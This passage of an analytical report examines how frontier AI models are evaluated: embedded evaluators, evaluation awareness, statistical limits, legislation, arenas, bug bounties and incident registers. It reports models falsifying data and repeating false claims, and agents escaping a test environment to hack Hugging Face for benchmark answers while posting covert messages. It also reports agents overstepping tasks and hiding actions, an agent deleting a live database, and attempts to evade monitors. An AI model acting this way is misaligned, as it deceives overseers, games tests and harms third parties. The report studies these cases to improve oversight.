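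OpenAI's own scope test had found no such attacks. The two tests exposed the model to different temptations, and the institute based its test on conduct it had seen in July. This is a good reason to have several testers who think of different things that might go wrong.

The institute found no sabotage when Astra worked on AI safety research at a simulated company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or did not correct them. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do.

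### How much access evaluators get

An outside tester who can only send questions to a finished model learns much less than an employee, who can read its reasoning, try earlier versions and ask colleagues how they trained it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

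OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A company's right to delay or redact an evaluator's report is partly reasonable, since the report could reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw. But a delay of a few weeks could hold back a critical report until after the release date, too late to influence the decision. A redaction can also remove details readers need to judge how serious a finding is. Evaluators could reduce both problems by stating how long the company delayed the report and what kind of material it removed.

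The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them, whereas METR works at Anthropic under an agreement with the company. METR now also assesses both of the leading American developers, so if it lost its access or independence, outsiders would lose much of what they know about both.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes good results harder to trust. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Testers can no longer assume that such a model takes the situation to be real, although it may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it.

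Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this, and because Apollo had little time, it concluded that the low rates of misconduct it measured were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested at a rate of 9.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.8 per cent, against 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. To check whether these suspicions explained Astra's better record, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced one. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes the improvement more credible, but a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

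OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons during it about how it will be graded or monitored. The comparison is useful, but contamination nearly always raises a score, while evaluation awareness can raise or lower it. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

The institute doesn't yet know how well Astra's 60 attacks predict its conduct in the real world. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real environment. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they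 weren't allowed to do. The institute is running further experiments to test whether Astra's attacks depended on correctly recognising the simulation.

Recordings of real sessions, such as those behind Arena's index, largely avoid the problem but come too late to inform a release. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but the July incident shows how dangerous it can be to use the live internet, the most realistic setting.

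### Small samples and short tests

Formal evaluations, like public tests, have difficulty detecting rare failures. In the replay of employees' tasks, the monitor flagged neither model at level 4, which means misconduct as part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 after 54,218 tasks without a failure. OpenAI's customers may well give its models that many tasks within minutes.

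The smaller tests leave more room for error. The institute's 2 attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent. Apollo's figure of 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from only 100 runs, so the true rate could be from about 27 to 46 per cent. Even the low end of that range is far above Astra's 0.17 per cent, so the tests are much better evidence of the difference between the two models than of how either will behave elsewhere.

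### Dependence on the developer

OpenAI runs most of the tests, writes the system card and decides what counts as good enough. Seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the new system card, as summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

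OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting. The decline in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been smaller or less serious, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it. To judge whether the company applied the same standard to both, an outsider would need comparable scores for all three models and the failure rate at which OpenAI refuses to release a model.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to explain its figures. Fortune (2026) reports that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra states that scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the card gives 55.4 per cent for the model's attacks on the forbidden system, while OpenAI gives 48 per cent in the launch announcement for what seems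 to be the same test.

OpenAI revised the card several times after the release. On 9 September it added a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that it had measured with the wrong configuration. Publishing a list of these changes is good practice, but anyone who adopted the model on its first day did not have the fuller account or the corrected scores.

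Outside evaluators depend on the developer even to compare models. Apollo could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Competition can also affect the safety standard a developer sets. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If each developer sets its own standard, the stricter one risks losing customers to the other, regardless of which is right about the danger.

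### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the law.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to define in advance which risks they will accept. They must test for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must report their reasoning and test results to the EU's AI Office. They must also report serious incidents.

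The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It therefore turns much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do by choice into a commitment, although the developer still decides what risk is acceptable.

Since August 2026, the EU has had the power to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These powers let officials act when they disagree with a developer's judgement.

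In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so OpenAI could no longer launch a model like GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgment alone. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, the evaluators would not need a company's invitation. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, such as the owner of a software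 project that an agent attacks.

Lieu has backed a narrower bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. That ability would help after a bad release, unless the developer had let people download the model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, and at that pace it could release about seven more versions in that time.

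## Can public testing replace formal safety evaluation?

Developers run most formal safety tests themselves and decide what counts as a pass, so some people would rather rely on public testing. The strongest claims for it come from Arena and its investors, who would profit if others accepted these claims, and from researchers who want anyone to be able to check a developer's figures. None of them proposes abolishing formal tests. Their arguments are convincing for harms that users can see, such as bad coding advice, but much weaker for help with making a biological weapon.

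### The case for testing in public

Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, hopes that "Arena-tested" will become "the Good Housekeeping seal for AI", a sign that millions of real users have validated a system. Midha was then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to LMArena, the firm led its $100 million seed round together with the University of California's investment office. Both investors would gain if developers came to need such a seal. Midha acknowledges that staying neutral under commercial pressure will be a substantial challenge.

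In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast with LMArena's founders, Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks written only by experts are no longer enough and that critical uses of AI need real-time testing. Midha also expects LMArena to add safety-critical assessments.

Public testing has an advantage in finding bad coding advice because so many people take part. Suppose a model's code fails with one old version of a database program. A safety team would probably never test that version, but among millions of visitors someone may well run the code with it and get an error message.

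New prompts help by making answers hard to memorise. LMArena reported in 2025 that about 70 per cent of each month's prompts were new, and concluded that no model could prepare for them, however many variants its developer tested. But a developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4.

LMArena believes that evaluation should be open to everyone rather than confined to laboratories. Anyone can vote in its arena, but the company decides which votes count and how often each model appears.

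The research group Transluce argues for open evaluation that does not depend on votes. Its essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* points out that public benchmarks let outsiders check developers' claims about ability, while reports on behaviour use different methods and seldom give enough detail to hold a developer to account. Transluce wants shared tools for testing behaviour. A psychiatrist, for example, could write a simulated conversation with a suicidal user, run it on every company's model and publish the transcripts. Other people could dispute the scoring or notice behaviour the psychiatrist missed. Transluce also has a stake in the question, since it evaluates models itself and is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

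Published transcripts would work well for coding advice, because any programmer could rerun the code. But a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, so the openness that Transluce values could not extend to such transcripts.

An arena also falls short of the Good Housekeeping seal in this comparison. The magazine has its own specialists test a product before granting the seal, and it offers a refund or replacement, within limits, if the product is defective. A high arena rank comes with no such promise. A seal is also useful only if some products fail to get it, whereas every model on the leaderboard is "Arena-tested", whatever its rank.

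### What voters cannot find out

Criminals can use a new model as soon as the public can. With coding advice, a delay in finding a fault usually does little harm. If a model recommends a discontinued software library, its developer can fix this a week after release, and some users will have wasted an afternoon. But if the model has given someone workable instructions for making a pathogen, that person will still have them after the fix.

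An arena, like an open contest, could not safely invite visitors to try to get dangerous instructions from models. If they tried anyway, their votes would probably favour the more dangerous model, since refusals tend to lose. Few visitors could tell whether the instructions were correct, whereas a programmer can run two pieces of code and vote for the one that works.

Crowd votes are good evidence that a program runs but poor evidence that it is secure. The code for an online shop can take orders perfectly and still let a stranger read every customer's address, and a shopkeeper with no security training might well vote for it.

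Voters cannot stop a release. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but the company could have ignored them. If people had downloaded the model, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

### Replies to these objections

Developers can put unreleased variants in an arena, which partly answers the objection about timing. They can learn from the votes that a new variant writes worse programs while they still have time to change it, although nobody else gets the result. Arena testing comes too late for biological risks, because strangers can already use a variant on a public website. Its developer should finish testing for those risks before putting it there.

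Organisers can also restrict who takes part, as Gray Swan does in its private contests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack the model's safeguards. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets past the safeguards for many questions, and use it to get answers to ten set questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI (2026) turned a later version into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

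OpenAI's programme is a sensible way to use outside talent on a dangerous task, but it is no longer public testing, because OpenAI chooses the testers and the questions, and the agreement limits what anyone else can learn about the results. The programme also tests only the safeguards. Judging whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory still takes a specialist.

Advocates of public testing have a stronger argument when they say that formal evaluators are few and depend on developers. According to METR, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Earlier in 2026, a single METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR can now afford more staff, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026,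 but it still has no right of access to developers' systems.

The shortage of evaluators also weakens the EU's code of practice, which exempts developers that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version otherwise kept outside evaluation mandatory, despite earlier discussions about removing that requirement.

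The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much evaluators depend on developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. They took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first sign of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

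METR and Redwood later investigated, but OpenAI limited the scope of their work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told readers to imagine the public's anger if an aircraft manufacturer did the same after a crash. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites.

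This is a serious criticism of formal evaluation, especially since the attack began during one of OpenAI's own tests. But arena voters could not have prevented it, because one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. Fortune calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence, which would address the problem more directly than further public testing.

### Legal protection for outside testers

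Outsiders can also support formal evaluation by finding flaws in released models and reporting them to the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that researchers took a legal risk by doing this. The companies' terms of service banned much of this work, such as getting past a model's safeguards, and a company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing.

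Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that the generator's images resembled existing works. Fees lost through such suspensions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars. The paper withholds the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how common the problem was.

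The paper proposes a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or reading their data. The company would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith, since it could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

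Someone who reports faulty code hardly needs legal protection, because asking for code breaks no rules. But a researcher testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon must send much the same requests as a terrorist, and the company cannot easily tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Even then, a company can promise not to sue but cannot protect anyone from criminal charges.

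OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

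In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour that any company can adopt. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, so it benefits when more companies invite testing. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

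### Bug bounties

Legal protection removes a risk for testers, and a bug bounty encourages them to look for flaws by paying for those they report. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers, for example, attacks in which hidden text makes an agent leak a user's private data, if they work at least half the time.

This rule makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes attacks that seldom work, even though a criminal can repeat them until one succeeds. The public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI handles biological risks through private programmes. Ordinary bad coding advice would probably not qualify either, because a report has to show a plausible and material harm. The bounty is therefore most useful for problems between these extremes, such as hijacked agents, which outsiders can demonstrate without learning anything very dangerous.

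### Incident registers

An incident register collects failures so that people can look for patterns. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone or hid what it had done. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

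METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from anonymous companies. The large number from Anthropic may simply reflect how much it publishes, so ranking companies by these counts would penalise them for being open. METR also warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

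Other registers draw on public reports. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, for example, lists a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. These registers do not need the developer's cooperation, but they can only include incidents that have become public.

Incident registers are useful for coding agents because many failures are visible and recoverable. Transluce's essay describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a startup's live database in July 2025, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Other users who read about it could limit what their own agents can delete. With biological weapons, the first incident to become public might be an attack. Recording near misses, such as a model giving a tester a dangerous answer after its safeguards failed, would be more useful,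 but developers hold most of that information.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Supervised tests with secret questions

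Public benchmarks leak, and users of private benchmarks have to trust the owner. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system modeled on supervised exams such as the SAT, a US university admission test, to address both problems.

On PeerBench, a contributor writes a test and registers a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change. All registered models take the test, and at least three reviewers look at parts of it and grade its quality from −1 to 2. Once the test is retired, it no longer counts towards new scores, and PeerBench publishes the questions, the models' answers and the reviews, which anyone can then check for mistakes.

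A model's score is a weighted average over the tests. Each test's weight depends on its quality grade and its contributor's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

A newcomer with no reputation who writes a test graded 1 gets a weight of 0.7. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6 for a test graded 0, so reputation can make up for most of the difference in quality. Reviewers can see each other's grades and gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which could discourage a reviewer who is the only one to notice an error from reporting it.

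A prototype is running, but it does not yet meet the proposal's standard, which is that all models would ideally take the same unseen test at the same time in a sealed environment. The prototype sends questions to models through their developers' APIs and scores new models as they arrive. A developer could therefore record the questions and train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for quick results, and they expect a new model's score to become fair once the older tests are retired.

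PeerBench would work well for coding tests, because software can run each model's program and check the result. It would be unsuitable for testing knowledge of biological weapons, because it eventually publishes the questions and answers. Keeping those tests secret forever would avoid spreading dangerous information, but the public could no longer check them for mistakes. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks and suggest that a neutral body such as NIST, the American standards agency, could host it.

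### Rankings that users weight themselves

An arena's overall ranking depends on what its visitors ask. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the prompts in a set of 135,634 LMArena votes concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", yet voters chose a winner in 79 per cent of these comparisons.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose which categories count and how much, which can change the ranking considerably. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company that needs help with spreadsheets would miss those three if it looked only at the overall ranking.

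Ten people with experience in AI tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. The study suggests that such a tool can help people interpret a ranking, but it did not test whether they then chose better models.

Smaller categories also make the results less certain. With 53 models and 53 mid-level categories, each model has on average about 97 battles per category. A win rate based on 97 battles has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so many differences between models could be due to chance.

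Counting only the votes on coding still makes an arena a better check on coding advice, but filtering votes by topic would not help with biological weapons, because reweighting votes adds no information about a danger that voters could not judge.

### Publicly funded arenas

Arena sells services to the companies it ranks. Public funding would avoid this conflict of interest, and France has already tried it with Compar:IA. A government might be tempted to favour its own country's companies, but Compar:IA shows no obvious sign of this, since its default ranking put a model from the French company Mistral far below its place in the raw votes.

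More public money could bring in more French votes on coding advice, but it would not make the voters better at judging answers. To test for biological weapons risks, governments would do better to fund bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, which can hire specialists and test models before release.
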